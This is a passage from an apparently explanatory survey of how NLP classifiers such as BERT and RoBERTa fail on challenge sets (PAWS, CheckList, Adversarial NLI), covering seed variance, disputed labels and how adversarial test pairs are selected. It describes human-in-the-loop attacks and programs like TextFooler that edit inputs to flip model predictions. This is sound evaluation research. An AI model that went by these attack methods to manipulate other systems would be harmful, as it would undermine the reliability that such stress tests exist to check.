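Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* that a classifier relying heavily on word overlap will call every one of these pairs a paraphrase. Then s = 1 and t = 0, so its accuracy is π. If BERT accepts all the true paraphrases, its 33.5% accuracy means that it rejects only 3% of the non-paraphrases. If the best model in the re-test also accepts all the true paraphrases, it rejects 29% of the non-paraphrases. If it misses a tenth of the true paraphrases, that figure rises only to 33%, so it still wrongly accepts most non-paraphrases.

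BERT trained on QQP gets an area under the precision-recall curve of 35.1% on PAWS-QQP. A random ranking would get about 31%, the share of pairs that are paraphrases. BERT's scores barely distinguish scrambled questions from true paraphrases, so no threshold, however strict, would separate them well. After training on PAWS pairs, BERT gets 83.1%.

Better pretraining helped much less on PAWS than on HANS. Tu and colleagues compared BERT trained from random weights with four pretrained models. They fine-tuned each for up to 20 passes through the data, far longer than usual.

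| Model | HANS, trained on MNLI (%) | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

When a model's rule gives the wrong answer on most of a test, random mistakes in applying the rule raise its score towards 50%. The untrained network's lead over BERT-base on PAWS-QQP is therefore not a sign of better understanding. Random mistakes could also explain part of the later rise to 50.9%.

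Models trained on other paraphrase data also do badly on scrambled sentences. MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, is an older and much smaller set of sentence pairs from news articles. Gupta and colleagues report that OPT-350M trained on MRPC scores 68.2% in-domain but 48.8% on PAWS-Wiki, where always answering "no" would score 55.8%.

But this table lists the model that lost the least accuracy, a rule that favours weak models. About two-thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so OPT-350M may have learned little more than to answer "yes". A more accurate model could have scored higher on PAWS-Wiki and still missed the table because it lost more, so the table does not establish 48.8% as the upper limit for models trained on MRPC.

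### Fifty-three small tests for duplicate questions

PAWS mixes many kinds of swap in one score. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing, splits a task into simple abilities and tests each one separately. In one of their user studies, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The tests come in three types:

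- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with a known answer, like a unit test for a piece of software.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should affect the answer. If two duplicate questions ask why India signed a treaty, replacing "India" with "Nauru" in one of them should make the model stop calling them duplicates.

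Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on their 19 QQP classifiers, all of which score about 89% or more on QQP itself. The table shows how many tests the best model of each family did very well or very badly on, and how many a larger model scored at least ten points lower on than a smaller one from the same family.

| Model | Tests with at least 95% accuracy | Tests with less than 60% | Tests with a drop of ten points or more |
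|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion weights | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-2-XL | 14 | 19 | 10 |
| T5, 11 billion weights | 24 | 8 | 12 |

None of the five reaches 95% on more than 24 tests, or 45% of the total. T5 has the fewest very low scores, so size or its extra training on labelled tasks does help. But the improvement is uneven, and a larger version can lose an ability that a smaller one had. (RoBERTa and DeBERTa come in only two sizes here, which gives them fewer chances to lose one.)

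On seven tests, none of the 19 models scores above 60%. Five of the seven are minimum functionality tests, and the table shows three of these.

| What the test checks | First question | Second question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant opening sentence | My pet cat eats soy. Is it normal for animals to eat soy? | My pet monkey eats soy. Is it normal for animals to eat soy? | duplicates |
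| Order in a one-way relation | Is Elizabeth beating Adam? | Is Adam beating Elizabeth? | not duplicates |
| "Or" against "and" | Is Taylor King an educator or an accountant? | Is Taylor King simultaneously an educator and an accountant? | not duplicates |

The test with Elizabeth and Adam works like PAWS but uses four-word questions, so the length and grammar of PAWS sentences cannot be the whole reason that models fail on them. An inability to handle swaps cannot explain the failures either. T5-11B gets 98.9% on the part of HANS that includes swapped subjects and objects when fine-tuned on SNLI, but no more than 60% on the Elizabeth and Adam test when fine-tuned on QQP. The most likely cause is the QQP training data, which almost never required the model to use word order.

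Some of these failures may be defensible given the training data. Quora aims to keep one page for each question, and a single page about a match could answer both "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" and "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?", so a model trained on Quora's labels might reasonably treat the two as duplicates. This would not justify the errors on most PAWS pairs, though, because someone asking how a bad person becomes good does not need a page about how a good person becomes bad.

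Word overlap also fails to explain the results of the pet test. The two questions differ by only one word, yet models still tend to label them as non-duplicates. The change from "cat" to "monkey" seems to drive the prediction, even though the actual question is about animals in general. Replacing one noun probably does change the question most of the time in QQP, so this looks like another pattern learned from the training data, but one that leads models to miss real duplicates instead of accepting false ones.

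The number of tests a model passes is an imperfect measure of its quality. Most of the minimum functionality tests have "not duplicates" as the correct answer for every example, and a model that never changes its answer passes every invariance test. A program that always answered "not duplicates" would therefore pass at least 31 of the 53 tests, more than any model in the table, despite scoring only 63% on QQP. Tests that require opposite answers are more informative when read together. One CheckList test swaps the names in "Is Hannah engaged to Isabella?", which leaves the meaning unchanged. A model that ignores word order will pass this test for the same reason that it fails on Elizabeth and Adam. Failures on two of the seven listed tests are hard to interpret because the printed example labels contradict the tests' titles.

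Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer models with 13 billion weights, Llama-2 and Tülu-2, on QQP, and neither did better than T5-11B.

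## Examples written by people to defeat a model: Adversarial NLI

HANS and PAWS test shortcuts chosen in advance. In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid workers to search for weaknesses in a running classifier by trial and error. They then trained a stronger classifier on the workers' examples and repeated the process, for three rounds in total.

### The collection loop

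A worker on Mechanical Turk received a premise, usually a passage of several sentences, and a target label. The instructions described the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the target label. The classifier labelled the pair at once, and the worker could see the probability it gave to each label. If the classifier chose the target label, the worker tried again with the same premise, up to five times in round 1 and ten in later rounds. If the classifier chose another label, the worker explained why it had probably gone wrong, and other people checked the pair.

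The check is essential because the easiest way to make a classifier seem wrong is to write a hypothesis that doesn't fit the target label. Two people labelled each pair. If both agreed with the writer, the pair counted as a verified error, and if only one did, a third person decided. When two checkers agreed on a different label, Nie and colleagues adopted that label but used the pair only for training. They discarded pairs on which nobody agreed. Workers earned a bonus for each verified error.

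One premise from round 3 is a news report about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. The target label was entailment, and the worker wrote "The Lamppost was stationary." The worker explained that "Lampposts don't typically move". The model predicted neutral, but both checkers chose entailment. The report doesn't mention whether the lamppost was moving, so a reader has to supply that fact.

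The development and test sets contain only verified errors. The training sets consist mostly of attempts that the model got right. The published error rates imply that only about 6% of the 162,865 training pairs are verified errors.

### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large, several copies | RoBERTa-large, several copies |
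| Its training data | SNLI and MNLI | the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | the same as in round 2, plus round 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides and an older NLI set |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts with a wrong answer, before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
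| Attempts with a verified error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Median time per verified error | 125 seconds | 189 seconds | 157 seconds |

FEVER is a set of factual claims paired with evidence. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so workers could not exploit the quirks of a single training run.

The workers' success rate fell by more than half after round 1 and then rose slightly. The rise came from the new genres, since on Wikipedia premises alone the rate of verified errors fell again in round 3, to 6.9%. Training on each round's pairs made the next model harder to defeat on familiar text, although the switch from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger model, may also have contributed.

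The checkers rejected many of the workers' pairs that seemed to defeat the model. They confirmed 62% of these pairs in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. When real errors become harder to find, a larger share of the apparent errors come from doubtful labels.

### Accuracy with and without ANLI training data

The table gives test accuracy in percent. An asterisk marks the kind of model that people tried to fool in that round. No round used XLNet, another pretrained network of the same period.

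| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 92.9 |
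| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 to 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |

RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI scores 70.5 points lower on round 3 of ANLI than on SNLI. Random guessing would score 33% on round 3. Training on all three rounds roughly doubles its accuracy on rounds 2 and 3 but leaves it below 50%. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with an equal number of ANLI pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 3 development set rose from 27.1% to 42.0% and its SNLI accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement does not come from having more data. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that adding 600,000 pairs from MNLI and FEVER improved results on ANLI by only 0.6 points.

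Some of the improvement may come from hypothesis cues. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full mixture with and without the premises. It scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds with them, and 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% without them. The premise therefore adds 24 points in round 1 but only two or three in the later rounds. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test pairs. They rule out poor training data by showing that RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone still reaches 86% on MNLI. That is good evidence that the training pairs teach inference in general, but it doesn't show how the model gets from about 25% to almost 50% on rounds 2 and 3. Learning the workers' writing habits could explain most of that gain.

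Part of the ANLI test set was written by workers who wrote none of the training data. Models trained on all the data score three to five points lower on this part than on the whole test set, while models trained without ANLI do no worse on it. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but a drop of this size is about what one would expect if the models had learned some habits of individual writers.

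### What the pairs demand

ANLI's premises are much longer than those of earlier sets. Nearly all exceed twenty words, compared with 14% in SNLI and just under 40% in MNLI. The hypotheses are about as short as usual, so a model has to find the relevant detail in a passage that mostly doesn't affect the label.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) explain the difficulty more fully in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development pairs with the kinds of inference that decide the label. A pair can have several tags, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

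| Tag | What the label depends on | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | dates, ages, counts and rankings | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic | word meanings, negation, "and" and "or", comparisons, cause and effect | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference | who or what a name or pronoun stands for | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky | word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
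| Reasoning | outside facts, or how plausible something is | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

A second annotator tagged 200 of the pairs and agreed with the linguist 92% of the time on these broad tags. Agreement on the finer subdivisions was only 75%, which is weak for tags that apply to few pairs.

Outside knowledge matters in about six pairs out of ten. The lamppost is one example, and another hypothesis depends on knowing that Rwanda has no coast. SNLI workers wrote about scenes that the captions described almost completely, so their pairs rarely needed such facts.

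Numerical pairs often involve a person's or a film's age. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders* as a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis gives its age as both 41 and 15. The label is entailment, which was correct when the worker wrote the pair in 2019. A model that calculated the ages for 2026 would get 48 and 22, reject the hypothesis and be marked wrong.

Some of the tricky pairs have labels that a logician would dispute. In one story, Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. "All" logically entails "some", and the model predicted entailment. The worker and both checkers chose contradiction, because in conversation "some" usually implies "not all".

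The share of numerical pairs fell by 2.3 points between rounds 1 and 2. Williams and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to handle numbers, so that workers had to try something else, but a difference this small between two samples of 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. The much larger drop in round 3 comes from the new genres. Numbers matter in 39.7% of all the Wikipedia pairs, compared with 17.2% of the news pairs and 3.5% of the fiction pairs. Combining the Wikipedia figure with the percentages for rounds 1 and 2 shows that numbers still matter in about 40% of the Wikipedia pairs in round 3, so workers were defeating the strongest model with numbers as often as before when the premise contained them.

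No single kind of inference accounts for the low scores. The round 3 RoBERTa model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.52 on numerical pairs and 0.41 on reference pairs, with the other kinds in between. Williams and colleagues also find Wikipedia the easiest genre for this model, at 0.55 against 0.22 to 0.26 for the others. That comparison is biased against the other genres because all of their pairs come from round 3, where workers selected pairs that fooled this model, while most of the Wikipedia pairs come from earlier rounds.

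### The objection from selection

Every ANLI test pair was included because a particular model got it wrong, so BERT's score of 0% on round 1 does not measure how often BERT makes mistakes. Across all round 1 attempts, BERT predicted the label the worker intended about 70% of the time. The RoBERTa models did so about 83% of the time in rounds 2 and 3, although the workers were paid to find their errors.

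Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They point out that any model that makes errors would score zero on a test made up only of those errors. Selection also removes examples that test what the model in the loop can already do, so a later model could lose one of those abilities without losing any points.

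Their further concern is how such a test ranks new models. A new model can score well by making fewer errors than the old one, or by making just as many errors on different pairs. Suppose two models each label 90% of the workers' pairs correctly, and a test keeps only the pairs that the first model got wrong. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model scores 90% on this test. If they make exactly the same errors, it scores zero. In general, the test measures

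P(new model right | old model wrong),

which depends on how similar the models are as well as on how good the new one is.

### Do other models fail on the same pairs?

In ANLI's defense, later and quite different models also score low on it. T5-11B, the best model on ANLI in the re-test by Gupta and colleagues, got only 49.6% of round 3 right, even though none of the examples were written to fool it. ANLI also had the most room for improvement among the benchmarks that *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested prompted language models on.

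Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection more directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They fine-tuned 18 models from eight families on SNLI and MNLI and ran them on the ANLI development sets. On round 1, about half the models scored no better than chance, while the stronger ones scored significantly above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most models were at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models were clearly above it. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on both rounds, even though it had the sixth-best MNLI accuracy of the 18.

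The Round 1 results give the objection considerable support. BERT scores zero because the examples were selected for fooling it, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, gets almost half of the pairs right. The results from Rounds 2 and 3 fit the reply better, because models that weren't used to select the examples still do badly. They would score far above chance if their errors were unrelated to RoBERTa's.

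Selection still lowers RoBERTa's scores on rounds 2 and 3 after it has trained on ANLI. The comparison with XLNet in the earlier table shows this most clearly, since both models had the same training data. RoBERTa leads by 6.2 points on round 1, which was collected using neither model, but trails by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3. A developer who looked only at rounds 2 and 3 would choose XLNet, although RoBERTa is also slightly better on SNLI and MNLI. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped to create it.

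Williams and colleagues compared the predictions of about a dozen models and found that many make similar mistakes. The RoBERTa models' answers correlated with one another but not with those of other model families, which also suggests that a test built against one RoBERTa model is hardest for other RoBERTa models. However, XLNet was among the weakest models in this comparison and the strongest in Nie and colleagues' comparison, so at least one of the two sets of results may contain a technical error.

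Phang and colleagues could study only two models in the loop with ANLI, so they also ran a larger experiment with AFLite, which filters an existing test automatically. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the pairs, each on a different random part of the data, and removes the pairs that most of them get right. They applied it to the validation sets of SNLI and MNLI, using each of their 18 models in turn as the filter. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used its own pretrained network, and none rose.

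With the strongest model as the filter, no model scored above 45% on the MNLI pairs that remained, although most score between 80% and 90% on the full set. Nobody had written these pairs to be difficult. Low scores across many model families can therefore come from selecting the hardest pairs in a test on which the same models do well overall. The reply shows that ANLI's pairs are hard for classifiers in general, but a score of 50% on them is still not an estimate of how often a classifier would fail on new pairs, even new pairs from the same workers.

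### How far people agree on the same pairs

The original annotators also agreed less on the pairs that AFLite kept, so some of those pairs may be hard only because their labels are doubtful. If the same were true of ANLI, its low scores would be much weaker evidence that models are poor at inference.

Nie and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement P with the agreement expected by chance. With three balanced labels, chance agreement is 1/3, so

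κ = (P − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

Each pair has labels from the writer and the first two checkers, and could enter the test only if at least one of these checkers agreed with the writer. If all three people agree on a share u of the pairs, then P = u + (1 − u)/3, because a pair with one dissenter has one agreement out of a possible three. Substituting this into the formula gives κ = u. The published values of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 therefore mean that all three agreed on 72%, 69% and 68% of the pairs in the three rounds.

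Individual checkers agreed with the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in ANLI's three rounds, close to the 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MNLI. People thus seem to find ANLI about as clear as the older sets, while fine-tuned classifiers do far worse on it. But the comparison favours people, because ANLI's check removed half of the apparent model errors in rounds 2 and 3, and those were the pairs on which people had disagreed with the writer. SNLI's check removed only about 2% of its pairs. A fair estimate of human accuracy would need new people to label the finished test set.

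Wrong labels are probably rare. The linguist who tagged the development sets disagreed with 2% to 3% of the labels and considered another 3% or so ambiguous. These figures may be somewhat low because the linguist had to know each label to tag the inference behind it.

Most of the difficulty would remain even if we trusted only the unanimous labels in round 3, which cover about 68% of the pairs. If all of T5-11B's correct answers fell on those pairs, it would still get only 73% of them right, compared with 92.1% on SNLI.

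## What a gap can mean: a shortcut, chance between training runs, or a fault in the test

A classifier that does well in-domain and badly on a challenge set is often relying on a shortcut, as people usually conclude. But an unlucky training run or wrong labels in the test can produce the same result. What to do next depends on the cause, since better training data won't help if the fault is in the test.

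### What a shortcut costs in-domain

Suppose a feature occurs in 5% of the pairs and predicts the right label in 90% of those. A classifier that follows the feature whenever it occurs, and gets every other pair right, is wrong on 5% × 10% = 0.5% of pairs, so it scores 99.5% on a random test split. If every pair in a challenge set has the feature, and the feature predicts the wrong label for half of them, the same classifier scores 50% there.

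A half-point difference is easy to miss, because an accuracy of 90% on a test set of 10,000 pairs has a sampling error of about 0.6 points either way. A classifier with this shortcut could easily get the same score as one without it.

A shortcut gives the wrong label for an even smaller share of the training pairs in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that support and contradict each of the three HANS heuristics. The last column of the table gives the contradicting pairs as a share of the 392,702 pairs in the training set.

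| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share it gets right (%) | Cost in-domain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2 | 0.07 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7 | 0.02 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5 | 0.01 |

A model may learn little about word order even from the 261 pairs. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, by predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000, that count against the overlap rule and that the negation shortcut doesn't cover.

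The scarcity of counterexamples is only part of the cause, though. SPINN did better than ESIM on parts of HANS after training on the same data. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that some models can use it better than others.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

Pretrained models could do better on HANS because they learned enough grammar from their pretraining text to manage without counterexamples, or because they still need counterexamples but learn more from each one. Tu and colleagues tested these explanations by removing the counterexamples.

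In one experiment, researchers sorted MNLI's non-entailed training pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then deleted increasing numbers of pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap, and retrained the models. Once they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than a network without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did no harm. Pretraining had helped the models learn from high-overlap counterexamples, but the models still needed those examples in the training data.

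The experiment doesn't show how few counterexamples are enough. The 6.4% cut removes about 25,000 pairs, but Tu and colleagues count only 727 non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Most of the deleted pairs therefore had high but incomplete overlap, and the models had probably learned from those too.

Rare examples also take longer to learn. Tu and colleagues tracked BERT's progress on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes through the data to approach zero. Accuracy on similar pairs in the development set kept rising until about the tenth pass, while overall accuracy stopped rising at around the fifth. A developer who stops training when in-domain accuracy levels off will do so before the model has learned all it can from the counterexamples.

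### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Fine-tuning involves chance because the new classification layer starts with random weights and the program shuffles the training pairs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MNLI 100 times, changing only those starting weights and the order of the pairs. The table gives the lowest, average and highest accuracy among the 100 runs. All the HANS rows are for non-entailed pairs, and the indented rows are single templates.

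| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| – clause after "if" or "unless" | 14 | 41 | 70 |

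The runs differ by 1.2 points on MNLI and by 50 points on the lexical overlap pairs. On entailed pairs, every run scored at least 93% in each part of HANS, so the variation is almost entirely in how often a model correctly labels a pair as non-entailed.

The original HANS experiments reported one BERT model, which got 0% on swapped subjects and objects. Another run of the same procedure might have got two-thirds of them right, leading readers to a very different conclusion about what BERT learns from MNLI. Other findings from that model hold across runs. None of the 100 runs got more than 4% on the passives or 14% on the subsequence part, so those failures come from the training method rather than chance. Even the best run did little better than guessing on the lexical overlap pairs.

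The averages also fit the counterexample account. Subtracting the nested counts in the earlier table gives the number of MNLI counterexamples for each separate part of HANS: 189 for lexical overlap, 14 for subsequence and 58 for constituent. BERT's average accuracy on the three parts, 28%, 5% and 13%, follows the same order. With only three groups this could be a coincidence, and many of the 189 are probably the negation pairs that a second shortcut explains.

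Runs with similar in-domain scores can make different predictions. On average, two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the MNLI development pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 are counterexamples of the kind HANS contains. In one, a man leaves a horse named Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis uses the same words with the horses' names swapped. MNLI therefore tests word order, but with too few pairs to affect the score.

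McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally attractive low points, and that small chance differences early in training decide which one a model reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the models by basin, a connected region of weight settings in which the loss stays low, and got essentially the same two groups as when dividing them by their scores on the lexical overlap pairs. Models that had learned to use some grammar were in one basin, and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words were in another.

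### Why tests built from templates vary most

Zhou and colleagues trained each of their models ten times and found a difference of about four points between the best and worst runs on HANS, and about ten points on the numerical part of the Stress Test. The four-point difference is consistent with the range of 50 points, because they used the overall HANS score and the 50-point range is for the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, which make up only a sixth of the test. That range becomes about eight points overall, and ten runs will usually cover less of it than a hundred.

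To find the source of the variation, they split it into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model labels pair i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let N be the number of pairs. The variance of the accuracy A across training runs is

Var(A) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first sum measures how unstable the individual answers are, and the second measures how much answers to different pairs change together. For BERT on HANS, the first sum alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual standard deviation is 1.51. On MNLI the two figures are 0.18 and 0.24. Almost all the instability on HANS comes from pairs that become right or wrong together, mostly pairs from the same template.

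The overall score on HANS varies between training runs with about 230 times the variance expected if its 30,000 pairs were unrelated, which is as much as it would vary on a test of about 130 unrelated pairs. Scores on SNLI-hard, whose sentences people wrote one at a time, vary little between runs.

In-domain differences between runs can also mislead, because some of them depend on which pairs happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each BERT model on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset drawn from news articles. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of test pairs. Choosing the top 15% of runs by validation accuracy raised test accuracy by only 0.09 points. For the larger model the two standard deviations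 were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from differences in quality between runs.

### What a single run can support

A single run can show that one model fails, which may be all that someone with a finished model needs to know, but it is poor evidence about a training method. With a standard deviation of 12 points across runs on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, two methods' scores from one run each would have to differ by about 33 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. With five runs of each method, the averages would still have to differ by about 15 points. Detecting a true difference of five points would take more than 40 runs of each.

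The overall HANS score varies less between training runs. Its standard deviation is 1.5 points, so a difference of about four points between single runs is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the score is steadier partly because it includes the entailed pairs, which nearly every model gets right.

Choosing the run with the best in-domain score does not solve the problem of chance variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues compared accuracies at successive points in training and found correlations above 0.95 among SNLI and the two halves of MNLI, but much lower correlations between these sets and the challenge sets. They also tried choosing the model on 80% of a challenge set and testing it on the rest. BERT's average rose from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical part of the Stress Test. However, the standard deviation across seeds did not reliably shrink,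 and on the word-overlap part of the Stress Test it grew from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running each model several times and reporting the two parts of the variance along with the average. A large second part is a sign that the model treats many test pairs alike, so the score may depend on a few decisions.

### When people disagree about the label

One of the 526 MNLI pairs that every BERT run got wrong has the premise "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's." The hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The pair's MNLI label is neutral, presumably because there could have been other campaigns.

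The same pair appears in ChaosNLI, for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new labels for each of about 1,500 pairs from SNLI and about 1,500 from MNLI. For this pair, 66 people chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction. The language model Llama 3.1 405B also chose entailment, which counts as an error on MNLI even though most of the labellers chose it.

Madaan and colleagues, in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 MNLI predictions that counted as errors by this Llama model and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in all of them. This is suggestive, but they don't report examining 40 correct answers in the same way, and ambiguity is common among those too. In one of their examples, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is that there are no apologies about it. Llama's answer, contradiction, matches the MNLI label, but only 40 of 100 people chose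 it, while 48 chose entailment.

When Madaan and colleagues replaced the original labels with the ChaosNLI majority, 32% of the MNLI labels and 25% of the SNLI labels changed. These shares don't represent the full datasets, because the ChaosNLI pairs are much harder than average. Llama 3.1 405B scores only 64.0% on the MNLI pairs with the original labels and 69.7% with the majority labels, so the new labels remove less than a sixth of its errors. Accuracy on these pairs fell for one of the six models compared, Mixtral 8x7B.

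Some of the remaining errors are on pairs where people were closely split, for example 48 to 40, so the majority label doesn't establish the correct answer. Llama 3.1 405B was most accurate on pairs where people agreed, and its accuracy fell as disagreement grew. This pattern was less clear for the smallest Llama model.

### How much of a gap wrong labels can explain

Disputed labels in MNLI lower in-domain accuracy, which makes the gap smaller, so they do not explain a low score on HANS or PAWS. Only faults in the challenge set make the gap larger. If a share w of the challenge labels is wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 1 − w, so the faults add at most about w to its gap.

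For most of the hard sets w is small. Three linguists got 97% of their HANS sample right, which leaves about three points for bad labels. On ANLI, the linguist who tagged the development pairs rejected or doubted 5% to 6% of the labels, while the best model's gap on round 3 is 42.5 points. (Selection against particular models is a larger concern for ANLI than its labels.)

SNLI-hard may be an exception because of how the filter works. A hypothesis-only classifier is more likely to fail on a pair with a wrong label, so wrong labels are more common in the hard part. Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with 7.3% of the SNLI labels they checked. If the filter sent half of such pairs to the hard part, about 11% of the labels there would be doubtful, compared with about 5% in the easy part. Doubtful labels could then account for more than half of the best model's accuracy gap of about ten points between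 the two parts. This estimate depends on a sample of 300 pairs and a guess about the filter, but it is a reason not to attribute every remaining error on SNLI-hard to a shortcut.

### Machine edits that change the right answer

Attack programs such as DeepWordBug have a more serious problem with labels, because researchers count a changed prediction as a success on the assumption that the correct label has stayed the same. But a program can also change the prediction by changing what the sentence means. If it turns "There are animals outdoors" into "There are animals indoors" and the model switches from entailment to contradiction, the new prediction is correct but still counts as a successful attack.

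Gupta and colleagues checked this assumption for five attack programs and 19 models, using 100 MNLI examples and GPT-4 to judge the new labels. For three of the programs, the edits changed the correct label about 40% of the time on average. The rate was higher for BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words that fit the context but may not mean the same as the originals. It was lower for DeepWordBug, which only alters letters.

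GPT-4's judgments have an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. If its mistakes are equally common on changed and unchanged labels, an observed wrong-label rate of 40% among the edited pairs corresponds to a true rate of 33% to 38%.

Gupta and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if the correct label stayed the same and a separate classifier failed to recognise the text as edited. TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2-XL, on MNLI examples the model had labelled correctly, is 94.9% by the usual measure and 6% by this stricter one. Changed labels explain only part of this drop, because the researchers had trained the separate classifier on TextFooler's edits.

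These results cast doubt on published attack success rates, but much less on the main challenge sets, because people checked the PAWS and ANLI pairs, and the tautologies added in the Stress Test cannot change a pair's correct label.

### Fine-tuning on a few challenge pairs

Even when the labels are right and the result holds across runs, a gap does not show whether the training data lacked something or the model could not have learned it anyway. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) propose separating the two by taking a model already trained on the original task, training it further on a small number of challenge pairs, and retesting it on both the original test set and the remaining challenge pairs.

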